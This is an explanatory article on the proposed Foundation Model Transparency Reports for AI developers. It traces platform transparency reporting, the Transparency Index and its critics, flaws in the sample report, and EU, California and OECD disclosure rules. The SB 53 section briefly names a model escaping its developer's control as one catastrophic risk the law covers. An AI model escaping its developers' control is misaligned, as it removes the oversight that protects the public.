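# Foundation Model Transparency Reports: a proposed disclosure norm for AI developers

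## Why were transparency reports proposed for AI developers?

A Foundation Model Transparency Report is a standardized report about a foundation model that its developer would publish at regular intervals. Foundation models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, are large AI models trained on broad data and adapted to many uses. Rishi Bommasani, Kevin Klyman and six other researchers at Stanford, MIT and Princeton proposed the format in 2024 in *Foundation Model Transparency Reports*, a paper for the AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society. They modeled it on the reports that internet and social media companies have published since 2010 about government demands and content removal. Those companies began reporting only after public controversy, and the researchers wanted AI developers to start earlier.

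### Reporting by internet companies

Google published the first transparency report in April 2010, as an online tool. Its chief legal officer, David Drummond, explained in *Greater transparency around government* (2010) that governments regularly asked the company to remove content or hand over user data, and the public had little data on how often this happened. The tool gave totals by jurisdiction for July to December 2009, and Google promised new figures every six months. Drummond said he hoped that "greater transparency will lead to less censorship". According to Bommasani and colleagues, Google disclosed over 1,200 requests from 36 jurisdictions that year. That number can only refer to content removal, since the United States and Brazil alone made more than 7,000 requests for user data in the first reporting period (Boulton, *U.S., Brazil Lead World in Data, Content Removal Requests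 from Google*, 2010). In the second release, that September, Brazil had the most removal requests, with 398 in six months, more than double the total from second-placed Libya (MacMillan, *Google Says Brazil, Libya Make Most Demands to Pull Content From Internet*, 2010).

Such figures describe governments as much as they describe Google. A platform that wants to keep its access to a country has a reason to comply quietly with the government there. Publishing the requests lets the public see how much pressure a government applies, although the incentive to comply quietly remains.

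The practice spread after 2013, when Edward Snowden's disclosures about surveillance by the US National Security Agency named companies that had handed over data. *A Spotlight on Transparency* (2020) describes a crisis of consumer confidence, after which many companies lobbied for permission to publish data on requests from intelligence agencies. Congress authorized such reporting in the USA FREEDOM Act of 2015. The digital rights organization Access Now has compiled the reports in its *Transparency Reporting Index* since 2014. By its count, 6 companies reported in 2012 and over 60 in 2015, and 88 had published a report by 2021.

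The reports also grew in scope. In 2015 the online marketplace Etsy became the first platform to report on how it enforced its own rules against users. Advertisers and users later pressed other platforms about their enforcement. Much of the pressure for broader and better reports came from outside groups. The Electronic Frontier Foundation scored companies on privacy and free expression, and high scorers such as Apple and WordPress publicized their results. After New America and Harvard's Berkman Klein Center published a toolkit of good reporting practice, Twitter reworked its reports to follow it.

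A typical report now has four parts. The first two count government requests for information about users and government demands to remove content under local law, often with the share the company complied with. The third covers removals for copyright or trademark infringement, and the fourth covers enforcement of the company's own policies, such as how much hate speech it removed. Companies mostly publish aggregate figures because details of single cases could expose the users involved.

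Bommasani and colleagues, citing work by Rydzak, observe that new voluntary reporting by major platforms has declined steeply since 2021. Their example is X, formerly Twitter, which had stopped updating its transparency pages. According to Access Now's *Transparency Reporting Index 2025* (2025), X did issue a report in September 2024, but it also removed every report published since 2011 under its previous owners. Meanwhile, smaller companies, including some outside the technology sector, have started to report. An earlier Access Now analysis of 70 companies found that about 16 percent had missed at least one year since they began reporting.

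### What critics found wrong

Daphne Keller, a legal academic at Stanford, supported transparency reporting but raised some of the sharpest doubts about it. She had worked on it at Google, according to her *Statement of Daphne Keller* (2022) to the US Senate. In *Some Humility About Transparency* (2021), she admitted that she did not really know what "transparency" she was asking for, and suspected that few others did. Even obvious quantities, such as the number of takedowns or successful appeals, are complicated to count. Bommasani and colleagues make the same point about user counts, because a platform can remove duplicates by several methods and a reader who does not know which one it chose may misread the total. Keller's deeper objection was that aggregate figures convey only what a platform believes is happening. Independent researchers would have to see the content that the platform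 took down to find its mistakes or biases.

*How transparent are transparency reports?* (Urman and Makhortykh, 2023) compared 13 reports from 10 large companies with the Santa Clara Principles, a list of content moderation disclosures drawn up by academics and human rights advocates. No report met the principles in full. Nearly all gave government demands by country, but only Snapchat's gave complete figures, by country and type of violation, for the posts and accounts the company acted against on its own initiative. Apple and Amazon published nothing about such removals. No company gave full data on appeals, and six reports had no machine-readable data, which makes them laborious to compare.

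Urman and Makhortykh suggest that the imbalance may go back to the Snowden period, when companies had reason to show how they dealt with governments. It also suits the companies, which disclose more about governments' conduct than about their own. They use Zalnieriute's (2021) term "transparency-washing" for disclosure that focuses on procedure and so draws attention away from matters for which a company should be publicly accountable. The audit shows that companies could do this, since nobody else decided what went into the reports, but it cannot establish that any company intended to.

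Transparency reporting also costs money, because a platform must build and maintain systems to measure its moderation, often across many jurisdictions. Bommasani and colleagues report that some people question whether this spending comes at the expense of more substantive work on reducing risk. Keller worried that a platform might adopt cruder content rules because they are easier to classify and count, and that reporting might give a small platform one more reason to sell itself to a larger competitor. She still thought transparency was worth pursuing, but that demands for data should be limited and prioritized.

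### The Digital Services Act

Under the European Union's Digital Services Act, companies no longer choose what their transparency reports cover. Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population, must publish reports twice a year on prescribed subjects. They must also publish audits and share data with outside researchers, which partly addresses Keller's objection about unverifiable figures.

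Nineteen platforms reported in the first round. They had to disclose, among other things, their error rates, their median time to act on violations, and how many content moderators they employed for each language. X's report listed over 2,000 moderators whose primary language was English, and at most two each for Bulgarian, Croatian, Dutch, Hebrew, Italian, Latvian and Polish. A company would probably not publish that comparison voluntarily. Bommasani and colleagues concluded from X's figures that specific requirements produce informative reports.

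The proposal for foundation model transparency reports came before the EU had settled on a common format for platforms' reports under its Digital Services Act, and results since then have been mixed. Zornetta (2024), in *Is The Digital Services Act Truly A Transparency Machine?*, compared large platforms' reports from before and after the Act and found both progress and persistent problems. Mandatory templates took effect in July 2025. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, checked the first reports in the new format from eight platforms. The Act also requires platforms to send a record of each moderation decision to a public database, so the totals in a report should match the database. YouTube reported about 30 million decisions taken on its own initiative under its terms of service, excluding those on advertisements,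 but the database held 170,000. X reported nearly 21 million such decisions and had entered none. YouTube also claimed 47 million monthly users in the Netherlands, a country of 18 million people.

All eight platforms had problems, so prescribing what a report must contain does not ensure that it is correct. But the common format let Trujillo and colleagues run these checks with a program, whereas earlier researchers had compared reports with the database by hand.

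### From platforms to AI

Bommasani and colleagues saw foundation models as being where social media once was. They were widely adopted, increasingly used to get information, and opaque to outsiders. For social media, they argue, this opacity was directly related to serious harms, including the Rohingya genocide in Myanmar and the Cambridge Analytica scandal over Facebook users' data. In the preprint, they more cautiously call the harms "not entirely unrelated" to opacity. That wording is easier to defend, because none of the four usual parts of a transparency report would have covered the sharing of user data with outside firms, which was the issue with Cambridge Analytica.

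Most of the team that proposed transparency reports had already measured how little AI developers disclosed. Their 2023 paper, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, scored 10 major developers on 100 indicators, giving one point for each item of information a developer adequately disclosed. The mean score was 37. Meta came first with 54 and Amazon last with 12. Disclosure was poorest on what happens after a model's release and on the resources that go into it, such as data, labor and computing power, where three developers scored zero. No developer disclosed which market sectors or countries its model affected, or offered people a way to seek redress for harm. OpenAI stated in its technical report on GPT-4 that it would give no details of the model's size, hardware or training data, citing competition and safety.

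The scores depend on what the researchers chose to count, and a high score shows that a developer discloses a lot, not that it behaves well. The team did let the companies contest their results before publication, and eight of the ten did so. One figure is awkward for developers who call disclosure impractical: for 82 of the 100 indicators, at least one of the ten companies already disclosed the information, though no single company met more than 54. (The mean rose to 58 in 2024 and fell to 40 in 2025 under revised indicators, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*.)

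AI researchers already had ways of documenting their work. In 2018 Gebru and colleagues proposed datasheets, which describe a dataset, and Mitchell and colleagues proposed model cards, which describe a model's properties, tests and intended uses. Both consist of questions for the developer to answer. The questions in a datasheet include who created the dataset, why, and who paid for it. AI as Normal Technology's *How Transparent Are Foundation Model Developers?* (2023) acknowledges that the Index drew on these formats.

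Bommasani and colleagues nevertheless thought them too open-ended to serve as a reporting standard. A full set of answers is long, so each organization chooses which questions to answer and how thoroughly. Meta's model card for Llama 2 has most of the headings from the original proposal but doesn't answer several of the detailed questions under them. Urman and Makhortykh found much the same fault in the platforms' reports. The formats were also meant for AI researchers who wanted better scientific practice, whereas the 2024 proposal is meant for public accountability, so its questions are narrower and cover a wider range of subjects.

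A year before the proposal, two computer scientists at Princeton who later helped write it, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, called directly for transparency reports on AI. In *Generative AI companies must publish transparency reports* (2023), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argued that people were debating the harms of AI without data. Nobody outside the companies knew how many people asked chatbots for a diagnosis, or how often the answer was wrong. Conversations with a chatbot are private, unlike much of the content on social media, and tests before release cannot show what people will do with a model afterwards.

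They wanted companies to report on three kinds of harm: people using a model to harm others, e.g. by making deepfakes; users relying on false medical, legal or financial information; and harmful output that nobody requested, such as the sexualized images that the Lensa app produced from women's selfies. A company would define each category of harmful output, explain how it detects that output, state how often the output occurred, and assess how well its safeguards worked. If the output broke the terms of service, the company would also describe how it enforced them.

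Reading every conversation would cost too much, but a small sample is enough to estimate how often a problem occurs. Software can pick out the conversations about medicine, and an expert can then judge whether the advice was wrong. Narayanan and Kapoor expected companies to object to the expense and to the legal and reputational risk of publishing bad results. They replied that the expense was justified and that the purpose of the reports was to expose poor performance. They accepted that nobody can compile such figures for models that people run on their own machines, so for open models they assigned the duty to the cloud services that host them.

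The 2024 proposal kept this demand and added many others. Developers would still use sampling to estimate how often users break the rules, instead of only counting the violations they catch. They would also report on how they built the model and on its capabilities, risks and safeguards. The Index's 100 indicators would determine what the reports cover. Bommasani and colleagues justify the wider scope by how the information could be used. For example, information about training data bears on bias and copyright lawsuits, and information about labor bears on the conditions of the people who label that data. Tech Policy Press' *Constructing Transparency Reporting for AI Foundation Models* describes the proposal as a move from what developers should disclose, which the Index covered, to how they should disclose it.

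Bommasani and colleagues mainly wanted to establish the habit of reporting while the AI industry was still young, alongside whatever governments came to require. Social media platforms had begun to report only after outsiders documented their harms, and financial disclosure rules in the United States also followed crises. Congress created the Securities and Exchange Commission in 1934, after the crash of 1929, and tightened the rules in 2002, after the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. The researchers conceded that transparency would not make anyone better off unless other changes followed.

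Starting early makes it harder to know what to count, because the industry is still young. In her essay, Keller advised lawmakers to choose the data slowly and then be very reluctant to change it, because companies rebuild their internal tools around whatever they must count. The Index's team revised its indicators for the 2025 edition because the industry had changed so much, so a developer that had built its reporting around the 2023 list would have had to adapt it within about two years.

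## What would a report contain?

The proposed report would list the 100 indicators in the 2023 Index, each with the developer's answer. Bommasani and colleagues chose this form after drawing six principles from the strengths and weaknesses of social media companies' transparency reports.

Social media reports at their best already follow three of the principles. They are centralized, with the information in one place where people know to look. They are structured, usually in the same four parts, so readers can tell what a report will cover. The better ones also give context, such as what the platform counts as a "user".

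The remaining principles address faults in those reports. Someone other than the company should specify the contents, because a company that chooses for itself can leave out unflattering information. Contents and layout should be standardized so that researchers can compare companies or pool their figures. Companies should also state the methodology behind each statistic.

### The 100 indicators

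A fixed list of indicators would determine most of what a report contains. The list has three groups, which the Index divides into 23 subgroups. These would serve as the report's headings.

| Group | Indicators | Subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Upstream | 32 | Sources, size and licensing of the training data; pay and protections for the people who label it; compute, energy and emissions; training methods |
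| Model | 33 | Size and architecture; outsiders' access to the model; capabilities, limitations, risks and safeguards, with tests of them |
| Downstream | 35 | Release and distribution; usage policy and its enforcement; user data; changes between versions; affected people, countries and market sectors; redress |

Each indicator has a definition, often with a minimum level of detail. For compute, Bommasani and colleagues want the number of operations to at least one significant figure, and the developer must say whether it covers only a single training run or also earlier experiments. A description of risks must cover both ordinary use, such as biased or made-up output, and malicious use, such as fraud. Other definitions are loose; any meaningful discussion of water or metals, even an incomplete one, satisfies the indicator on broader environmental impact.

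Outsiders wrote the list and every developer would answer the same one, so it provides independent specification, standardization and structure. Centralization depends on where the developer publishes the report. People can get Meta's Llama 2 from GitHub, Microsoft Azure, Hugging Face and other places, so they may never visit Meta's own site. Bommasani and colleagues therefore want the report to accompany the model wherever it is available, and suggest that governments could collect all developers' reports in one database.

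That leaves context and methodology. A list of subjects cannot explain how a developer arrived at a number, and the researchers gave three examples instead of general rules for doing so.

### Context and method

The first example, a good piece of carbon accounting, is the estimate by Luccioni, Viguier and Ligozat (2022) of emissions from BLOOM, an open language model built by BigScience, a large research collaboration. They stated which stages they counted: manufacturing the equipment, training the model and running it. They explained how they converted other greenhouse gases into tons of carbon dioxide. Their electricity total includes the power used by the chips, both computing and idle, and by the surrounding infrastructure, some of which earlier methods had left out. They also gave their source for the carbon intensity of French electricity. A reader who doubts one of these steps can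 change it and recalculate.

The second is a bad comparison of test scores. When Google announced its Gemini model, it set Gemini's result on MMLU, a standard test for language models, directly beside GPT-4's. Google had used chain-of-thought prompting for Gemini, in which a model writes out its reasoning before it answers, while GPT-4's score came from an ordinary prompt with five worked examples. Some of the gap could therefore be due to the prompts. Fourrier and colleagues (2023) also found that different software implementations of MMLU produced noticeably different scores and sometimes changed which model scored higher. Developers should publish the prompts and the code along with the score.

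The third example applies random sampling, which Narayanan and Kapoor had proposed, to violations of a developer's usage policy, many of which go undetected.

Suppose, for example, that a chatbot has 10 million conversations in a month and that automatic filters catch 20,000 violations, or 0.2 percent. Reviewers then read 5,000 conversations chosen at random and find 50 violations, or 1 percent, which implies about 100,000 violations in the month. Allowing for sampling error, the true total is probably between 70,000 and 130,000, so the filters catch between 15 and 29 percent of violations. A developer that published only the 20,000 would report about a fifth of the estimated total. If it then improved its filters, the published figure would rise, and users would seem to be behaving worse even if their behavior had not changed.

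Random sampling works badly for rare violations. If one conversation in 100,000 involved an attempt to make a weapon, there would be about 100 such conversations in the month, but reviewers who read 5,000 conversations chosen at random would have a 95 percent chance of finding none. The developer would have to sample suspicious conversations more heavily and then correct for the uneven sampling. Bommasani and colleagues allow for "other sampling methods" but do not describe any.

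The researchers also write as if the list covered how often violations occur, but none of the 100 indicators is named for it. The closest are "usage policy enforcement" and "usage reports". In their sample report, the entry for enforcement contains no figures, only a statement by Anthropic that it may warn users, change their safety settings or suspend their access.

### The sample report

Bommasani and colleagues put the sample report in an appendix to their preprint. No developer disclosed enough to fill a report alone, so the sample combines disclosures from nine. It covers the 82 indicators that at least one developer had met in the Index, using for each a developer whose disclosure set a good example. Most of the entries on data describe BLOOMZ, a later version of BLOOM. The entry on labor protections describes GPT-4, and those on energy and emissions describe Llama 2.

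No developer had met the other 18 indicators, several of which concern labor, usage statistics or the model's impact. The researchers left these out of the sample.

Some entries are much more specific than others. Google supports old versions of its PaLM 2 model for six months after the next stable release, according to its entry. Many other entries only refer the reader to a paper or a web page, which undermines the purpose of collecting the information in one place. According to the sample, Anthropic paid some workers by the task, with "frequent bonuses", and paid others significantly above California's minimum wage, but actual wages are not given. Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge that many entries need more context and that readers often cannot tell whether an answer is complete. They had learned some details of how developers enforce their policies only by breaking the rules themselves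 and seeing what happened.

The sample's development duration for Llama 2, "3.3M hours", shows why a figure needs a stated method. The Index defines this indicator as the continuous time needed to build the model, and 3.3 million hours is about 376 years. The figure almost certainly means chip-hours, the total hours run by all the chips. Converting it to calendar time requires the number of chips. The next line of the sample lists 256 chips, but they trained a different company's model, Stability AI's Stable Diffusion 2. A reader who used that number would wrongly conclude that Llama 2 took almost 18 months.

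The energy entry, "1 * 10^9 mWh", has an ambiguous unit. Strictly, "mWh" means milliwatt-hours, but the Index's definition uses it for megawatt-hours, which may have caused the confusion. Readers can test each interpretation against two other entries. Dividing the energy by 3.3 million chip-hours gives the average power per chip, and dividing the reported emissions of 539 tons of carbon dioxide by the energy gives the carbon intensity of the electricity.

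| If the unit is | Total energy | Power per chip | Carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Megawatt-hours | 1 billion MWh | 300 megawatts | 0.54 milligrams |
| Milliwatt-hours | 1 MWh | 0.3 watts | 539 kilograms |
| Watt-hours | 1,000 MWh | 300 watts | 0.54 kilograms |

The energy entry should probably read 1,000 megawatt-hours, because only watt-hours give believable results. A chip used for training can plausibly draw 300 watts, and 0.54 kilograms of emissions per kilowatt-hour is reasonable for a grid that burns some fossil fuel. This does not show that the figure is accurate, since someone may have calculated both the energy and the emissions from the chip-hours.

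An entry that read "3.3 million chip-hours at about 300 watts, or roughly 1,000 megawatt-hours" would have prevented both mistakes. Bommasani and colleagues remarked that Meta's figure for duration needed more explanation, but didn't point out that it couldn't be a duration. Another entry, on how BigScience filtered harmful material from BLOOMZ's training data, describes LAION-5B, a collection of images. BLOOMZ is a text model, and elsewhere the sample lists two text collections as its training data.

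These are slips in an illustration that the researchers, not the developers, compiled. They still matter because the format is meant to let people compare many reports at once. A program that read the energy entry in the Index's unit would overstate Llama 2's energy use by a factor of a million.

### Withheld information

Bommasani and colleagues expect developers to object to filling in some fields because the information costs too much to produce, exposes them to legal liability or helps their competitors. In such cases the developer should keep the field, mark the information as unavailable and, if possible, give the reason, so that readers can tell a refusal from an oversight. (The sample does not follow this rule, since it omits the 18 unmet indicators.) Developers do not have to fill in a minimum number of fields, so a report consisting mostly of refusals would still fit the format.

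"Foundation Model Transparency Reports" cites OpenAI's report on GPT-4 as an example of a clear refusal to disclose. Because OpenAI cited competition and safety together for everything it withheld, readers can't tell which facts it considered dangerous and which it merely wanted to keep from rivals. A model's size, for instance, seems more useful to a competitor than to a criminal. The proposed report could improve on this because each fact has its own field, where a developer could give a reason for withholding it.

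Some of the indicators concern information that may be dangerous to publish. One is whether outsiders can reproduce the developer's tests of intentional harm, and the sample notes that OpenAI published the prompts for some of its tests. Publishing prompts is harmless enough for many kinds of misuse, but if the test is whether a model can help someone make a pathogen, the questions and good answers to them might also help that person. For tests of capabilities, Bommasani and colleagues accept a justification from developers who cannot make the test reproducible. The White House's voluntary commitments of 2023, on which the proposal builds, similarly call for developers to publish results on dangerous capabilities only to the extent that doing so is responsible.

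The proposal has no rule for hazardous information. It does not set a test for what counts as hazardous, or provide for a regulator or auditor to see the details in confidence. The developer alone decides what to withhold, and the public has to trust that decision. This is a serious gap, because the information developers have the best reason to withhold concerns some of the gravest risks.

In the Index, developers could earn a point by stating explicitly that they did not share certain information, and the researchers recognized that companies might exploit this. They cannot have applied the rule to every refusal, since OpenAI openly declined to discuss compute and received only one of the seven points for it. Nobody scores the proposed report, so the question of how much credit an honest refusal deserves does not arise.

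### Timing, checking and cost

Bommasani and colleagues want developers to publish "on a periodic basis" but name no interval. A single interval would suit some entries better than others, because a report would cover one model or family of models, whose training data does not change after release, while how people use it may change every month. The researchers describe how US financial regulation handles this by requiring listed companies to file annual and quarterly reports, and a separate notice after a sudden event such as a bankruptcy. For harms that need a quick response, they suggest a separate system like the US Food and Drug Administration's database of adverse drug reactions, which receives over a million reports a year.

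The proposal does not include an audit either. This is surprising, because the researchers agree with critics that social media companies' figures may be wrong when outsiders cannot check them, and they credit auditing standards with making financial reports trustworthy. The indicators do provide a partial check. Nine of the 33 model indicators concern tests that third parties can run or repeat, and two upstream indicators give outsiders access to the training data. The proposal has no similar check for wages, energy use or policy violations. An outsider could at most notice that the figures are inconsistent, as with Llama 2.

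Companies could also disclose a lot without revealing anything important. Bommasani and colleagues reply that their fixed list stops companies from choosing only the subjects that suit them. It does, but a company can still choose what to say about each subject, as the entry on wages shows. The definitions set minimum levels of detail, which would help if somebody enforced them.

The researchers do not estimate what reporting would cost. They ask developers to publish their reporting costs so that policymakers can weigh them against the benefits. They also expect a single report to save work for a developer that has to satisfy several governments. It would do so only where those governments accept the same information in the same form.

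The most basic objection, which the researchers concede, is that disclosure may change nothing. In the Index paper's example, a developer that discloses paying data workers one cent an hour earns the point for wages, while one that pays $20 an hour without disclosing it does not. Bommasani and colleagues also make a more modest argument for a list, which is that they believe some companies are silent on certain subjects only because nobody there has considered whether to disclose them. A list would prompt companies to consider it and would help employees who favor disclosure argue for it.

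### The EleutherAI critique

Soon after the Index appeared, Lambert and three co-authors (2023) criticized its indicators. They argued in *How the Foundation Model Transparency Index Distorts Transparency* that the Index really measures how well a company documents a commercial product. EleutherAI, a research group that develops open models, also published the critique. The critics acknowledged that they were not neutral, since they had worked on BLOOMZ or belonged to institutions that had.

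The critics mainly objected that the Index treats a model and a paid service as the same thing. A company that runs a chatbot can say how it handles appeals from banned users, but a research group that releases a model for anyone to download has no such process. Nor can the group know how many people use the model, or in which industries, without spying on them. The critics counted more than 10 indicators that could not apply to BLOOMZ but still lowered its score. Lambert's version of the post adds that a small group of named people had prepared BLOOMZ's data, so disclosing wages would have meant publishing their salaries.

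The critics also thought that the Index gave too little weight to what researchers usually mean by transparency. Releasing a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behavior) and its training data earns only three points out of 100. GPT-4 scored 48 although OpenAI had released neither. The critics argued that a company could raise its score by hiring people to write documents, which large companies can afford more easily than small ones. They also accused the Index's team of overlooking information that BigScience had published. EleutherAI's own count gave BLOOMZ 85, far above the Index's highest score.

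The Index's team answered some of this in correspondence that the critique quotes. They said a developer could earn the points on user data by disclosing that it did not store or sell any. The critics replied that researchers should not have to deny everything that someone might ask about. The team also said that six indicators reward the release of weights, and the critics replied that GPT-4 had earned five of those six points even though OpenAI had not released its weights.

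Much of the critique concerns scoring and does not apply to the proposed report, which produces neither a total nor a ranking. Inapplicable questions also become less of a problem. BigScience could write "we do not monitor downloads" without penalty, although "not applicable" ought to be a separate answer from "unavailable". Narayanan and Kapoor wanted the cloud services that host open models to report on how those models are used, but in the 2024 design those services would only help distribute the developer's report.

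The objection about paperwork is stronger here because a developer would have to update its answers regularly. Large companies could spread that expense over many more customers than a small laboratory could.

The point about weights and data also holds, and the lack of an audit makes it more important. Anyone with the skill and the hardware can test a model whose weights are public and look in published training data for copyrighted or personal material. A closed developer could fill in the same fields with a few sentences that nobody outside the company can check, and its report might look just as complete.

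## How much of this do governments already ask for?

Developers would have less work to do to produce the proposed report, and would find it harder to refuse, if they already had to give governments the same information. Bommasani and colleagues compared the Index's 100 indicators with six government policies as of February 1, 2024, and found that 57 indicators appeared in none of them. Governments have since dropped some of those policies and added others. The European Union now requires developers to disclose much of the information, but mostly to its own officials. California requires developers to publish "transparency reports", but these contain little of the information.

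### Six policies in 2024

The policies differed in legal force as well as content. Negotiators had agreed on the EU AI Act, and President Biden's executive order on AI already bound the developers of the largest models. The AI Foundation Model Transparency Act was a bill introduced in Congress by Representatives Anna Eshoo and Don Beyer in December 2023. The other three were voluntary: a Canadian code with 22 signatories, 15 companies' commitments to the White House, and a G7 code of conduct.

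Each policy had one annotator, who compared it with every indicator. A policy matched an indicator if it dealt with the same issue, addressed developers of foundation models, and explicitly required them to share information.

| Policy | Who receives the information | Upstream | Model | Downstream | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Public, firms, government | 9 | 13 | 8 | 30 |
| US AI Foundation Model Transparency Act | Public | 10 | 7 | 3 | 20 |
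| G7 code of conduct | Public | 0 | 7 | 5 | 12 |
| Canadian code of conduct | Public, firms | 1 | 3 | 5 | 9 |
| White House commitments | Public | 0 | 6 | 1 | 7 |
| US executive order | Government | 0 | 4 | 1 | 5 |

The totals add up to 83 matches out of a possible 600, or an average of 13.8 per policy. The paper gives the average as 10, which is close to the median of 10.5 but wrong as a mean. This error does not affect the main finding. The full matrix in the preprint does contain 43 indicators with at least one match: 14 of the 32 upstream, 16 of the 33 on the model, and 13 of the 35 downstream.

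Five of the six policies called for descriptions of the model's limitations and of safeguards, and an evaluation of intentional harm. None covered the workers who label data or how a developer enforces its usage policy. None required enough detail for outsiders to repeat a developer's tests.

These counts depend on the judgment of single readers. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports that two people scored each company on each indicator for the 2023 Index and disagreed about 15 percent of the time. Deciding whether a vague clause in a voluntary code matches a narrow indicator is probably no easier. The readers tried to err on the side of finding too few matches.

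### Would one report save work?

The matrix only modestly supports the researchers' hope of lower compliance costs. Of the 43 covered indicators, 23 appear in a single policy (12 of them in the AI Act), so they involve no duplicate work to save. The other 20 appear in at least two policies, but half the policies were voluntary, and the policies applied to different developers. The executive order covered models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, with a lower threshold for biological data. The bill would have covered any model with over 30,000 monthly users or 100,000 monthly outputs.

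Governments also don't require all of this information to be public. The executive order required disclosure only to the government, and the AI Act reserves some information for regulators or business customers. A developer might show a regulator the details of a weapons-related test that it would never publish, so a public report could not replace the confidential one. The developer could still use the same measurements in both, such as the energy used in training. It would have to weigh the work this saves against the work of reporting 57 items that no government had requested.

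Some requirements are not among the 100 indicators, so even a complete report would leave them unmet. The Canadian code asks developers to keep a database of incidents after release, and the AI Act asks for the reasons behind key design choices and the maximum length of text a model can process.

### What became of the six policies

President Trump revoked the executive order on January 20, 2025. The Eshoo-Beyer bill lapsed that same month, when the 118th Congress ended.

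The White House commitments were meant to last until regulations covered substantially the same issues, and no federal regulation has yet done so. The administration that obtained the commitments has left office, and compliance was uneven even before then. According to research that Wan and colleagues cite, 11 of 16 companies that had signed by the end of 2024 had published nothing about how they protected their models' weights from theft.

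Canada intended its code as a stopgap until Parliament passed the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act. That bill died when Parliament was prorogued in January 2025, so the code remains voluntary. The G7 code is also voluntary, but since February 2025 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) has run a public reporting system for it. The EU AI Act became law in 2024, and its obligations for foundation models took effect on August 2, 2025.

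Without the executive order and the bill, the original comparison would cover 34 indicators instead of 43. The AI Act, the only binding policy left, accounts for 30 of the 34.

### The EU code of practice

The AI Act lists what developers of "general-purpose AI models", roughly its term for foundation models, must document. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, explains how to do so. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Transparency Chapter* (2025) includes a Model Documentation Form with set fields, much like the proposed report.

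The form is for the AI Office (which supervises these models for the Commission), national authorities, and companies that build products on the model. The developer should give those companies their part without being asked. The authorities see theirs only when the AI Office requests it, and the AI Office must state the legal basis for its request and ask only for what is strictly necessary. The form is not intended for the public. A developer that signs the code must publish contact details for requesting the information, but is only "encouraged to consider" publishing the information itself.

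The level of detail depends on the reader. The AI Office can learn the number of parameters (the values a model learns in training) and the training compute, each to two significant figures. National authorities get a range for the number of parameters and only the order of magnitude for compute. Business customers get a range for the number of parameters and no figure for compute or energy.

The form is more precise than the 2024 proposal on these points. It has separate entries for the calendar days of training and for "hardware days", the total across all chips. The sample report's entry for Llama 2 confuses the two. Developers must report energy in megawatt-hours, with the unit spelled out, and explain how they measured or estimated it. These details would make the numbers much easier to check, but only a regulator can ask to see them.

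A developer completes the documentation when it puts a model on the EU market and updates it when relevant facts change. It keeps old versions for ten years after the model's release there. Business customers can ask for further information they need to understand the model or comply with the Act, and the developer normally has 14 days to provide it. The developer may protect trade secrets, and recipients must keep confidential material confidential. Free and open-source models are exempt unless they pose "systemic risk", the Act's category for the most advanced models.

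The Open Data Institute (ODI) objected that many more people need easy access to the documentation and called for public transparency reporting. The drafters had limited ability to include it because the Act itself requires little public disclosure from foundation model developers.

Under a separate chapter on safety and security, developers of models with systemic risk must report their risk assessments and test results to the AI Office. They need to publish a summary only if it is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and they may remove sensitive details.

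### The public summary of training data

The main public disclosure the Act requires is a summary of the data used to train each model. Every developer must publish one, including developers of open-source models and those that did not sign the code. The AI Office issued a template in July 2025. Developers use it to divide the data by origin, such as public datasets, licensed datasets, web crawling, users and synthetic data, and to report the approximate amount of each type, such as text or images.

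For web crawling, developers list the top 10 percent of internet domains by amount of content supplied, or fewer for small companies. They don't have to list individual works, so an author could learn that a developer had crawled a site but not whether it had used a particular article. Developers can also describe licensed data in general terms to protect trade secrets. The summary is due when the model goes on the market. A developer that continues to train the model on new data must update the summary every six months, or sooner after a significant change.

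Developers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The AI Office's enforcement powers over newer models began in August 2026 under the Act's timetable, with fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. For companies that signed the code, the European Commission has said it will focus on whether they follow it.

By September 2026, the European Commission listed 21 signatories to its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. xAI had signed only the safety and security chapter, so it must show by other means that it meets the transparency and copyright rules. Meta was not on the list, but the EU AI Act still applies to companies that refuse to sign.

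### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, has applied since January 1, 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, the same threshold as in Biden's executive order. A developer must publish a transparency report on its website before or when it releases a new or substantially modified model.

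The basic report has seven items: the developer's website, a way to contact the developer, and the model's release date, supported languages, types of output, intended uses, and any general restrictions on use. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk, including the results and how far outside evaluators took part. The law defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as the risk that a model contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as an attack with biological weapons or a model escaping its developer's control.

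A system card or model card that contains these items counts as a transparency report. Developers therefore do not have to write a second document, but the law does not create a common format. Unlike social media reports, these reports are not due at fixed intervals. A developer that released no new model for two years would not have to publish a new report, however much people's use of the old model changed.

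The large developers must also publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risk, and review it every year. They send summaries of the risks from their internal use of models to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months. These summaries are not public.

SB 53 lets developers redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns permit, and keep the full version for five years. The 2024 proposal did not require anyone to keep the withheld information. SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law, and large developers face penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

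New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, similarly requires large developers to publish information about their safety protocols.

### The OECD framework

The OECD's framework is a voluntary questionnaire for organizations that develop advanced AI systems and want to show how they apply the G7 code. The questions cover seven areas, including how an organization identifies risks, secures its systems, reports publicly and labels AI-generated content. The OECD publishes the answers online, and organizations are expected to update them annually. This makes the framework the only one of the three instruments with a regular public reporting cycle.

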